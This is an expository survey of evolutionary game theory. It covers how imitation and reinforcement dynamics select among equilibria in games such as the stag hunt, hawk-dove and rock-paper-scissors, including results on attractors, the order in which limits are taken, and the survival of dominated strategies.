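# Which outcomes survive when players imitate and learn: the limits of evolutionary and reinforcement processes in games

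## Games, adaptive processes and the limits that are taken

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Its best-known idea, the Nash equilibrium, is a list of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided players may randomise. *Basins of Attraction* argues that existence alone is poor evidence that an equilibrium will occur. Players could reach one by reasoning, which requires them to know a lot about the game and about each other's reasoning. They could also reach one by adapting. People, animals and programs copy neighbours who are doing well, or repeat whatever worked last time, and the pattern of play shifts as a result.

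Evolutionary game theory studies adaptation of this kind. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) dates the field to papers from the 1970s in which the biologist John Maynard Smith used games to explain why animals in conflict often display instead of fighting. Economists took it up later, partly to justify Nash equilibrium without assuming brilliant players. This succeeded only in part, because in some games no reasonable adaptive process settles at an equilibrium. A broader and more useful question is what remains after such a process has run for a long time.

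### Three small games

In a normal-form game, each player chooses a strategy without seeing the others' choices and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's choice. Payoffs represent offspring in biology and preferences in economics. A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Players value a mixed strategy by its average payoff. A pure profile lists one pure strategy for each player.

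Three two-player games will serve as examples throughout. The tables give the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

| Hawk-dove | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

| Rock-paper-scissors | Other plays rock | Other plays paper | Other plays scissors |
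|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, hunting hare always earns 3, while hunting stag earns 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Both-stag and both-hare are strict equilibria, meaning that a player who switches alone earns less (3 instead of 4 from both-stag, 0 instead of 3 from both-hare). There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, so that stag earns 4 × 3/4 = 3 on average, the same as hare. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because a player can switch to any single action in the mix without losing anything.

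Both players get more if both play stag, but stag is the riskier choice. Against an opponent equally likely to play either action, hare earns 3 on average and stag only 2. The equilibrium whose action does better against such an opponent is called risk-dominant, and here that is both-hare. Risk dominance matters a great deal once players make occasional errors.

Hawk-dove is a contest over something worth 2. Two doves split it, and a hawk facing a dove takes all of it. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning 2 or suffering an injury worth −4, so their average payoff is −1. One player choosing hawk and the other dove is a strict equilibrium, but the players need some way to settle who takes which role. If they are interchangeable strangers, the only equilibrium is the symmetric one, in which each plays hawk half the time and both actions earn 1/2.

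Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every pure profile at least one player would do better by switching. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/3.

### From players to populations

Much of the theory replaces the two players with a large population whose members meet at random, each using a pure strategy. A population state is the share of members using each strategy. In a one-strategy state, all members use the same strategy. A population state is a Nash equilibrium when every strategy in use earns the highest available payoff, so the half-hawk, half-dove state is an equilibrium even though no member randomises.

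The same numbers can therefore describe a population in which half the members always play hawk or one in which every member plays hawk with probability 1/2. Maynard Smith's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy concerns the second kind of population. Such a strategy, once common, does better than any rare mutant, pure or mixed. In hawk-dove, the half-and-half mix is evolutionarily stable. A mutant who plays hawk with a different probability *q* earns as much against incumbents as they earn against each other, but against another mutant, an incumbent earns 2(*q* − 1/2)² more than a mutant does. In the stag hunt, hare and stag are each evolutionarily stable, but the 3/4 mix is not, because a few extra stag hunters make stag the better choice, and its advantage grows as more players switch to it. In rock-paper-scissors, a mutant does exactly as well as the 1/3 mix, so the mix can neither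 drive out the mutant nor be displaced by it.

Hawk-dove is also the simplest example of why analyzing only pure strategies can mislead. Comparing only the all-hawk and all-dove states to see which is likelier to last leaves out the mixed state, the only one where hawks and doves earn the same payoff.

### Copying others and repeating what paid

Adaptive processes come in two broad families, and what separates them is whose payoffs a player uses.

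Players who imitate learn from other people's payoffs. In the standard version, called pairwise proportional imitation, a player occasionally gets the chance to revise their strategy and compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population. If the other player is doing better, the first switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Suppose 80% of a hawk-dove population are hawks. Hawks then average −0.4 and doves 0.2, so only hawks switch, and the hawk share falls towards one half. With a large population and small steps, this rule yields the replicator dynamic, the differential equation in which the growth rate of each strategy's share equals its payoff minus the population average. Biologists read the same equation as births and deaths, with the type that has the higher payoff leaving more offspring.

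The theorems rely heavily on the fact that players cannot imitate a strategy nobody is using. A population that reaches a one-strategy state by pure imitation therefore stays there forever, unless the modeller adds mutation, a rare switch to a strategy regardless of its payoff.

In reinforcement, a player tries an action, sees the payoff, and becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. The player uses only their own payoffs and need not know that they are in a game. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a physics review, contrasts imitation, in which players look outward, with reinforcement, in which they look inward. Its examples of reinforcement range from the Bush-Mosteller model, an old psychological theory in which success makes an action more likely, to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running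 score for each action, usually takes the one with the highest score, and occasionally takes one at random.

The two families overlap mathematically more than this suggests. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin compared a version of Bush and Mosteller's learning theory with a model of biological evolution, and gave conditions under which the learning model also becomes the replicator dynamic in the continuous-time limit. The share of a population using an action in the evolutionary model corresponds to the probability that a single learner takes that action in the learning model.

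People seem to use both imitation and trial-and-error learning. Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62% of strategic choices and left 38% unexplained, and others in which people responded to what their neighbours did, not to what those neighbours earned. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the standard imitation rule, which depends on seeing payoffs. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) combines the two families by having players, each time they revise, learn by trial and error with some probability and otherwise imitate a neighbour.

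Many theorems about errors assume noisy best response instead of imitation or reinforcement. Under this rule, a revising player picks the action with the highest payoff against the current population state, apart from occasional mistakes. This requires more knowledge than imitation or reinforcement, so results proved for noisy best response do not necessarily apply to those processes.

### Three meanings of "survive"

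In the weakest sense, a strategy survives if the process does not drive its share of the population to zero. All three strategies in rock-paper-scissors survive in this sense under the replicator dynamic. If all three are present at the start and their shares are not exactly at equilibrium, the shares move around a closed loop forever.

A set of states survives if it is an attractor, meaning that it draws in every path that starts near it and contains no smaller set that does so. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the process ends at that attractor. Under the replicator dynamic, the stag hunt has two attractors. Populations that start with more than 3/4 stag hunters end at all-stag, and those that start with fewer end at all-hare. Hawk-dove has one attractor, the half-and-half state. In rock-paper-scissors, no loop draws in nearby paths, so the only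 attractor is the whole space of population states, and the definition rules out no outcome.

The remaining sense of survival applies to processes with persistent randomness, which can eventually leave any attractor. The invariant distribution gives the share of time such a process spends in each state over the very long run. A state survives if its share stays positive as the noise goes to zero, and it is then called stochastically stable. In the stag hunt, when players best-respond apart from rare, equally likely mistakes, only the all-hare state is stochastically stable. The population spends almost no time in the all-stag state, even though that state is an attractor and everyone earns more there.

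The invariant distribution alone does not settle which equilibrium a population will be in. According to Sandholm's survey, the wait between one equilibrium and another is extremely long when there are many players and errors are rare. Over any horizon that matters to a firm or a government, the population may stay in the basin where it started.

### The limits, and why their order matters

Exact results for a finite, noisy population are hard to get, so nearly every theorem pushes some quantity to an extreme. There are five common choices:

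- Long time. The process runs forever, and the theorem describes where it ends or how it divides its time.
- Small steps. Each revision moves the state, or a learner's probabilities, only slightly, so that jumps blur into a smooth path.
- Large population. Individual luck averages out, and the population state follows its expected motion.
- Vanishing noise. Players' errors become ever less likely.
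- Rare mutation. New strategies appear so seldom that the population has usually returned to a one-strategy state before the next one arrives. What matters then is the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole population.

Each of these limits can leave out behaviour of the original process. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, studied three step-by-step models that all become the replicator dynamic as their steps shrink. They applied each to a congestion game with two options, where an option pays less the more people choose it. The replicator dynamic always converges in this game, and the model of biological reproduction also converged at every step size. With pairwise proportional imitation, the outcome at large steps depended on where the equilibrium lay: some equilibria still attracted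 every path, some repelled nearby paths, and others gave way to chaos. Under exponential weights, a learning algorithm that favours actions with higher accumulated payoffs, every equilibrium became unstable once the steps were large enough, and chaos followed in almost every case. Even in a game this simple, then, proving convergence for small steps does not guarantee it for large ones.

By Kurtz's theorem, a standard result, the probability that a population stays as close as desired to the smooth path up to any time fixed in advance approaches one as the population grows. The theorem does not cover what happens if the process runs forever, when even very unlikely chains of events can eventually occur.

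The order of the limits can change the long-run result, as in hawk-dove under imitation. Imitation pulls the population towards half hawks, but chance can still carry it to all-hawk or all-dove, though this becomes drastically less likely as the population grows. Once everyone plays the same strategy, there is nothing different to copy, and only a mutation can move the population away. If the population size stays fixed while the mutation rate falls to zero, leaving a one-strategy state becomes rarer than reaching one, and the population spends nearly all its time in such states. If the mutation rate stays fixed while the population grows, reaching a one-strategy state becomes rarer than leaving one, and the population stays near half hawks.

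Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found this reversal, and Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, worked out how fast the weight on each state decays under either order. He also found that the discrepancy disappears when each strategy has at least one committed agent, who plays it no matter what. No strategy can then die out, and both orders lead to the half-and-half state.

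Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, proved that for noisy best response in two-strategy games, the order in which the small-noise and large-population limits are taken makes no difference. This result covers a good part of the literature, but not games with more strategies, for which *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) still listed the comparison of the two orders as future work. It also does not cover every model of coordination. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* reviews one in which everyone plays the efficient strategy in the long run if the noise goes to zero, but a large enough population mostly abandons that strategy if the noise is held at any small level.

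The same difficulty arises in biological models of reproduction. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006) takes different limits of a single model of births and deaths to derive two notions of stability that appear to conflict, the usual one for infinite populations and a newer one for finite populations. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) also considers weak selection, a common limit in biology in which the game barely affects reproduction. It finds that the formulas for fixation probability depend on whether this limit or the large-population limit is taken first.

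No order of limits is correct in general. Binmore and Samuelson argued that people experiment and blunder fairly often, so the population should go to infinity first in economic questions. Genetic mutations may be rare enough to justify the opposite order. The choice is an assumption about the world, and a theorem's conclusion depends on it.

### Two meanings of "implementation"

In one sense, a process implements an outcome when it produces the outcome without anyone computing it. For example, if a hawk-dove population reaches its equilibrium of half hawks by imitation, the process has implemented that equilibrium, even if no member knows what an equilibrium is.

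Economists usually say that a planner implements an outcome by choosing the rules of a game, called a mechanism, so that its equilibria produce what the planner wants whatever the players' preferences are. Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, objected that this definition assumes players reach equilibrium. In their alternative, a mechanism dynamically implements a goal if the outcomes that adaptive players approach in the long run match it, for every set of preferences and every adjustment process under consideration. They noted that this definition leaves out what happens along the way, which a planner may also care about.

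Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* considers a planner who sets road tolls without knowing how much delay each driver will tolerate, and who can observe only how many cars use each street. The tolls vary with current traffic. If drivers gradually switch to routes with higher payoffs, traffic reaches the efficient pattern from any starting point.

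## Theorems on continuous imitation: which states attract

Drivers who keep switching to faster routes end at an equilibrium, but players who adjust in a similar way in rock-paper-scissors can cycle forever. The payoffs determine which happens, and theorists have worked this out most fully for the replicator dynamic. The theorems about it describe a very large population whose behavior changes in very small steps, without errors or mutation.

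### From a copying rule to an equation

Write *x*ᵢ for the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, *F*ᵢ for that strategy's average payoff in the current population state, and *F̄* for the average payoff of the whole population. Each player gets a chance to revise about once per unit of time. Under pairwise proportional imitation, a player who uses *j* meets a user of *i* with probability *x*ᵢ and, if *i* pays more, copies that person with probability *F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ. Whichever of the two pays more, the net flow from *j* to *i* is *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ). Adding up these flows over every *j*, and remembering that the shares sum to one, gives the replicator dynamic:

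*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ − *F̄*)

The prime stands for the rate of change. If payoff gaps can exceed one, the copying probability must be multiplied by a constant, which changes only the speed. The players don't need to know average payoffs. In *Minicourse on Evolutionary Game Theory*, Sandholm (2018) derived the same equation for players who compare what they and the other person earned in a single random match.

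Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, studied players who remember only the latest round, see one other person's action and payoff, and want a rule that never lowers their expected payoff, whatever the probabilities of each action's payoffs. Only copying rules meet this requirement, and only if net switching between two actions is proportional to the difference in their payoffs. The simpler rule of copying anyone who did better can therefore lower expected payoff.

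Suppose that a safe action always pays 0.3, while a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays more on average, but when a gambler meets a safe player, the safe player does better 60% of the time. If everyone copies whoever did better, the population drifts to the safe action. Under proportional copying, where a player switches with probability equal to the payoff gain, the safe player switches with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the gambler with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The difference, 0.10, favors the gamble and equals the gap between the average payoffs.

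Schlag also described a rule that ignores the other person's payoff, in which players copy whoever they meet with a probability that falls linearly as their own payoff rises. Net switching is the same, so this rule also leads to the replicator dynamic. The dynamic can therefore describe people who see their neighbours' actions but not their payoffs, as long as they are more likely to copy when dissatisfied.

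### The stag hunt, solved

Let *x* be the share of stag hunters. Stag earns 4*x* on average and hare earns 3. With two strategies, the replicator dynamic reduces to *x*(1 − *x*) times the payoff difference:

*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(4*x* − 3)

The population does not change at *x* = 0, 3/4 and 1. The last factor is negative below 3/4 and positive above it, which gives the two basins described earlier. The equation can also be solved exactly, because (4*x* − 3)⁴ / (*x*(1 − *x*)³) grows in proportion to e³ᵗ. This quantity is zero at 3/4 and becomes infinite only at the two ends, so a population that starts anywhere other than 3/4 must approach all-hare or all-stag. A population that starts with 70% stag hunters falls to 1% after about 3.8 units of time, and one that starts with 80% reaches 99% after about 5.

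The boundary between the two basins is the hare payoff divided by the payoff from a successful stag hunt. If that stag payoff were 6 instead of 4, the boundary would fall to one half, and above 6, both players hunting stag would become the risk-dominant equilibrium. In any symmetric two-by-two coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin under this dynamic.

For hawk-dove, with *x* as the share of hawks, the equation is *x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*), and every mixed population converges to half hawks. Apart from a permanent tie, the only other possibility with two strategies is that one always has the higher payoff and takes over.

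### The folk theorem

With more strategies, the dynamics usually can't be solved exactly, but much can be deduced from the equilibria alone. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) give four statements linking a game's equilibria to its dynamics, known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. A rest point is a state in which no strategy's share changes, and it is stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close.

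- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. In an equilibrium, all strategies in use earn the same, so each earns exactly the average and none grows.
- Every strict equilibrium attracts nearby paths. If everyone uses strategy *k* and *k* is the only best reply to itself, it is still best by a clear margin when a few people do something else. The ratio of another strategy's share to that of *k* changes at the proportional rate *F*ᵢ − *F*ₖ, which is negative, so the ratio shrinks towards zero.
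- If a path that starts with every strategy present converges to a state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise some strategy would earn more than the average there, and also in all states nearby. Once the path was close for good, that strategy's share would grow exponentially, which a converging share cannot do.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. At any other rest point, some strategy that nobody uses would earn more than the average. If a handful of people took it up, their share would grow until the population had left the neighbourhood.

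The third statement requires that the path converge, and nothing in the theorem guarantees that it will.

None of the four statements holds in reverse. The half-hawk state attracts although it is not strict, and the 3/4 state in the stag hunt is an equilibrium but is unstable. The all-dove state is a rest point because there is no hawk to copy, but it is not an equilibrium, since a hawk would earn 2 there instead of 1. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that a rest point is an equilibrium exactly when no missing strategy would earn more than the population average. The difference between a missing strategy's payoff and that average is also the rate at which the strategy would grow if a few people introduced it.

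These false rest points come from pure imitation. In the Smith dynamic, a revising player considers a strategy at random, whether or not anyone uses it, and switches with a probability proportional to the gain. Sandholm showed that this process rests only at Nash equilibria. A small, steady inflow of newcomers who use every strategy has a similar effect. Hofbauer and Sigmund added such an inflow to the replicator dynamic. By a standard fixed-point theorem, the new equation must have a rest point with all strategies present. At that point, no strategy can beat the average by more than a small amount, which shrinks to zero with the inflow. Taking that limit gives a Nash equilibrium, so the argument is a population-based proof that every such game has one.

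According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the folk theorem holds for every smooth imitation process in which strategies with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates.

### Evolutionary stability, and Zeeman's game

Strict equilibria are always pure, so the folk theorem does not establish that any mixed state attracts. But an evolutionarily stable strategy, which can be mixed, attracts all nearby paths under the replicator dynamic. If it uses every pure strategy, it attracts every path that starts with all of them present.

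The proof uses the product of the strategies' shares, each raised to the power of its probability in the evolutionarily stable mix *p*. This product is largest when the population state equals *p*. Its logarithm changes at a rate equal to the payoff that *p* would earn in the current population minus the average payoff. Evolutionary stability means precisely that this difference is positive in all other states near *p*, so the product rises along each path there. In hawk-dove with a share *x* of hawks, the difference is 2(*x* − 1/2)², so the product keeps rising until half the population are hawks.

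Sandholm found it a little surprising that the argument works, because evolutionary stability concerns a population whose members all play the same mixed strategy. The replicator dynamic, in which each player uses a pure strategy, can give a different result, as an example in Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* shows.

| Zeeman's game | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
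| A | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When a third of the population uses each strategy, all three earn 2/3. This state is attracting: after a small disturbance, the population spirals back to it, and the deviation shrinks roughly like e^(−t/3). But the equal mix is not an evolutionarily stable strategy. Suppose everyone randomises equally except a few mutants who always play A. Against the incumbents, both types earn 2/3. Against a mutant, another mutant earns 0 and an incumbent earns −4/3, so the mutants spread and eventually take over.

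The results differ because the ratio of B to C can change only when people use pure strategies. In that case, a few extra A players hurt the B players most, so B's share falls fastest. Since A does well only against B, its advantage disappears. When the incumbents all use the same mix, B and C can only decline in the same proportion, so A keeps its advantage. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that evolutionary stability is both necessary and sufficient for a mix to attract if it must still do so when some players randomise.

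The equal mix cannot be evolutionarily stable. An evolutionarily stable mix of all three strategies would attract every path on which all three are present, but some of those paths lead to all-A, which is a strict equilibrium. A search for only evolutionarily stable strategies would therefore find all-A and miss the equal mix, which is also an attractor.

### One population against several

In all these examples, any player can meet and copy any other. Many games have roles instead, such as buyer and seller, and people copy others in their own role. Suppose that hawk-dove contests always take place between the owner of a territory and an intruder, who come from separate populations. Let *x* be the share of hawks among owners and *y* the share among intruders:

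*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*y*)
*y*′ = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − 2*x*)

Half hawks in both populations is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer an attractor. If owners become slightly more hawkish, intruders do better as doves, and then owners do better still as hawks. Whichever population starts with more hawks ends up all hawks, and the other ends up all doves. These two outcomes are the strict equilibria, which could not arise when players had no roles to distinguish them.

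The reason is general. We can measure each population by the logarithm of its ratio of hawks to doves, which is *x*/(1 − *x*) for owners and *y*/(1 − *y*) for intruders. The owners' logarithm changes at the rate 1 − 2*y*, which depends only on the intruders, and the intruders' logarithm changes at the rate 1 − 2*x*, which depends only on the owners. In these coordinates, a small patch of starting points can stretch and bend as the points move, but its area stays the same because neither population's rate depends on its own state. An attracting mixed state would have to shrink the patch towards a single point, so no mixed state can attract. In a single population, the rate depends on the population's own share of hawks, so starting points can converge on a mixed state.

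Hofbauer and Sigmund describe the same volume preservation for every game between two populations, after an adjustment to the speed of motion, so no point at which all strategies are in use can attract. Mixed states that use only some of the strategies cannot attract either, because they belong to a smaller game of the same form, so only pure profiles can attract. A pure equilibrium does not attract if another strategy does equally well against it, because nothing returns a population that has moved to that strategy. A point therefore attracts if and only if it is a strict equilibrium, and this extends to games with more than two populations.

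This result is strong because a game such as matching pennies has no strict equilibrium and so no attracting point. In *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, Ritzberger and Weibull (1993) took as known that virtually only strict equilibria attract under a broader family of dynamics, and asked which larger sets attract.

Which case applies depends on what players can observe. If members of a single population can see whether they are owner or intruder and choose accordingly, a strategy has to cover both roles, and no mixed strategy in the enlarged game is evolutionarily stable. Stability also depends on the copying rule. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite work in which the mixed equilibrium of two-by-two games with cycling best replies, such as matching pennies, becomes stable when imitators observe two or more people instead of one. Volume preservation holds for the replicator dynamic and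 a few closely related dynamics, but not for imitation in general.

### Games in which paths always settle

For some classes of game, convergence can be proved from the payoffs alone. The proofs all use a function of the population state that can only rise, or only fall, as play adjusts.

In a potential game, a single function captures all incentives. It rises whenever someone switches to a strategy that pays more. Under the replicator dynamic, it rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs across the population, so it stops rising only when everyone earns the same. Every path therefore converges to the set of rest points. If a path starts with all strategies present and converges to a single rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium by the folk theorem. Convergence to the set of rest points also holds for any adjustment rule under which growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated.

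With two strategies, every symmetric game is a potential game. The stag hunt's potential is 2*x*² − 3*x*, where *x* is the share of players choosing stag. It peaks at both ends and is lowest at *x* = 3/4. It equals 0 at all-hare and −1 at all-stag, although players earn more at all-stag, so a state with higher potential can have lower payoffs. Potential and average payoff rank states the same way when both players in a match always receive the same payoff, since potential is then half the average payoff.

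In congestion games, the state that imitation leads to typically differs from the one with the lowest average travel time. Suppose that one road takes 60 minutes regardless of traffic, and another takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. As long as anyone uses the first road, the second is faster, so imitation gradually sends everyone there and the trip takes 60 minutes. An even split would average 45 minutes. The planner's tolls discussed earlier are meant to close gaps of this kind.

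The second class consists of contractive games. When people switch strategies in these games, the payoff of the strategy they join improves by less than the payoff of the one they leave. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) introduced them as stable games. Hawk-dove is one example, and another is the war of attrition, in which the player willing to wait longer wins the prize and both players' payoffs fall with the time spent waiting.

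A strictly contractive game has a single equilibrium *p*, and the replicator dynamic converges to it from any state in which all strategies are present. Along the way, the sum of *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ), which measures how far the population state *x* is from *p*, decreases. Apart from its sign and a constant, this sum is the logarithm of the product used in the argument for evolutionarily stable strategies. Contractiveness makes that argument work everywhere instead of only near *p*.

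Hofbauer and Sandholm also proved convergence for many other adjustment rules, under a further condition on how switching rates depend on payoffs. Their result means that applied researchers don't have to analyse each dynamic separately. For example, *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* shows that its games belong to this class, and concludes that their unique symmetric equilibrium attracts under the replicator dynamic and many others.

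A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies leaves each player with only one. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more in every population state. The function here is the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the other's, which falls at a proportional rate equal to the payoff gap. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperators earn 2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defectors earn 3 and 1, defection always earns exactly 1 more, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks as e^(−t). Once a dominated strategy has nearly vanished, the next one to be removed does worse than its rival in every state the population can still reach, and its ratio begins to fall too. This argument extends to a range of imitation processes, but under many rules that do not rely on copying, dominated strategies survive in some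 games.

### Rock-paper-scissors and beyond

Rock-paper-scissors is contractive, but only barely. Moving towards another state never makes that state's strategies more attractive on balance, but it does not make them less attractive either. To see what this does to the paths, let a win pay *w* and a loss cost *l*, and follow the product of the three shares, which is largest when each is 1/3. With *r*, *p* and *s* for the shares of rock, paper and scissors, the product grows at the proportional rate

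(*w* − *l*)(1 − 3(*rp* + *ps* + *sr*))

The second factor is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so away from the equilibrium the sign of *w* − *l* determines whether the product rises, falls or stays constant. In the standard game, wins and losses are equal in size, so the product never changes. A population that starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors has a product of 1/32, so it moves along the curve where the product equals 1/32, a closed loop around the equilibrium. Paper spreads first, then scissors, then rock, and the population returns to where it began.

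If the gain from a win, *w*, is larger than the loss from a defeat, *l*, the product rises and every path with all three strategies present spirals in to the equilibrium. If *l* is larger, the product falls and paths spiral outwards, away from the game's only Nash equilibrium. They pass ever closer to all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors in turn, without settling at any of them. The closed loops of the standard game occur only when *w* and *l* are equal.

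Hofbauer and Sigmund report that this is typical of games with three strategies. Mathematicians have classified every way the replicator dynamic can behave in these games, and closed loops occur only in families, never as a single loop that attracts nearby paths. With four strategies, single attracting loops and chaos can both occur. Sandholm gave an example with one equilibrium that uses all four strategies, each played by a quarter of the population. A path that starts with shares of 24%, 26%, 25% and 25% circles this equilibrium irregularly. The third strategy's share climbs above 60% on some circuits and stays below 40% on others, and an approximate record of earlier circuits is little help in predicting the next one.

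## Theorems on which strategies die out

Even when a path cycles forever or moves chaotically, we can sometimes prove that a strategy dies out along it. Strictly dominated strategies are the obvious candidates, since a player who understood the game would never use one. If copying alone eliminates them, players who understand nothing about the game will also end up avoiding them. Whether it does depends on seemingly minor details of the copying rule.

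### The log-ratio argument

Under the replicator dynamic, a strategy dies out if another pure strategy strictly dominates it, because the ratio of its share to the other's keeps shrinking, as in the prisoner's dilemma earlier. The same reasoning covers many other dynamics. Let *g*ᵢ be the proportional growth rate of strategy *i*'s share, *x*ᵢ. For any two strategies in use, the logarithm of *x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ changes at the rate *g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ. A dynamic is payoff-monotone if the strategy with the higher payoff always has the higher growth rate.

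Suppose that *j* earns more than *i* in every population state. Under a payoff-monotone dynamic, the growth rate *g*ⱼ then exceeds *g*ᵢ in every state. Because growth rates vary continuously and the set of states is closed and bounded, the difference is always at least some positive number ε. The ratio *x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−εt), and since *x*ⱼ cannot exceed one, *x*ᵢ goes to zero. This holds even if the path does not converge. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, credits the result to Akin for the replicator dynamic and to Nachbar for payoff-monotone dynamics in general.

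The argument needs strict domination. If the two strategies earn the same payoff in some states, the difference in their growth rates can shrink to zero. The dominated strategy is then guaranteed to die out only under extra conditions, like those Bernergård and Mohlin (2019) worked out for price competition and auctions in *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*.

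### Domination by a mixture

A strategy can also always do worse than a mixture of two others without always doing worse than either one alone. Viossat uses a game like the following, in which one population faces an opponent who plays left or right (the numbers here are chosen for convenience).

| Payoff to the row | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9 | 1 |
| Middle | 4.5 | 4.5 |
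| Bottom | 1 | 9 |

Playing Top half the time and Bottom half the time earns 5 on average whatever the opponent does, so this mixture strictly dominates Middle. But each member of the population uses a pure strategy, so no one plays the mixture for others to copy, and at any moment either Top or Bottom may be earning much less than Middle.

The replicator dynamic removes Middle anyway. The average of the logarithms of Top's and Bottom's shares, minus the logarithm of Middle's share, grows at the rate 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so it goes to infinity. Logarithms of shares are never positive, so Middle's share must go to zero.

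The calculation requires growth rates to be proportional to payoffs, not just ranked in the same order. Suppose payoffs are amounts of food and growth depends on the square root of the amount eaten. Strategies that earn more still grow faster, so the dynamic is payoff-monotone. Let the opponent alternate between long, equal spells of left and right. Top and Bottom each have a growth term of √9 = 3 in good spells and √1 = 1 in bad ones, an average of 2. Middle's is always √4.5, about 2.12, so it outgrows both and takes over the whole population, even though it is dominated. This happens because swings in payoff lower the average square root, and Middle's payoff is constant.

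Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, found the condition that rules this out. A dynamic is convex-monotone if, whenever a mixture earns more than a pure strategy, the strategies in the mixture also grow faster on average, weighted by their probabilities, than the pure strategy does. If growth depends on payoff through some function *f*, then *f* must be increasing and convex, meaning that it never bends downward as the square root does. Under such a dynamic, every strictly dominated pure strategy dies out if all strategies are present at the start. The replicator dynamic only just meets the condition, because its *f* is a straight line.

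Their condition is also close to necessary. Whenever *f* is not convex, Hofbauer and Weibull could build a single-population game, without the artificial alternating opponent above, in which a dominated strategy survives from a large set of starting points. The game is rock-paper-scissors plus a fourth strategy, which is dominated by the equal mix of the other three. The population passes close to three states in turn, and in each of them players use the fourth strategy and one of the others, so some players always use the fourth.

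### Large steps

In discrete time, dominated strategies can survive even when growth is proportional to payoff. Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, assumed that a strategy's payoff is its number of offspring and that each generation replaces the last, so a strategy's new share is its old share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff.

| Payoff to the row | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C | Other plays D |
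|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.35 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
| C | 2.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

Strategies A, B and C form a game of rock-paper-scissors. An equal mix of the three earns about 1.117 against any of them and 0.1 against D, while D earns 1.1 against any of them and 0 against itself. The mix therefore strictly dominates D, so D is never a best reply.

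In continuous time, D dies out and the rest of the population spirals in towards the equal mix, because a win earns 1.35 more than a tie and a loss only 1 less. When each step is a whole generation, the population overshoots the continuous path at every step. Near the equal mix, the overshoot is stronger than the inward pull, so the distance from the mix grows by about 13% per generation. The population therefore moves outward until nearly everyone uses one or two of A, B and C. The average payoff there is at most 1.09, so D, which earns 1.1, is above average and spreads. Another strategy does far better (C earns 2.35 when almost everyone plays A), but hardly anyone is using it. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that D dies out only if A, B and C start with exactly equal shares.

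Their proof does not show how common D remains, but a variant of the example gives a figure. In this variant, some players always use D and the others, the optimisers, always choose the best reply to the previous generation's play. The optimisers all switch to the same strategy at once, so they tie when they meet each other. When half the population are optimisers, an optimiser earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a D player earns 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. D players earn more than optimisers when they are rarer than this and less when they are more common, so the population settles at half and half.

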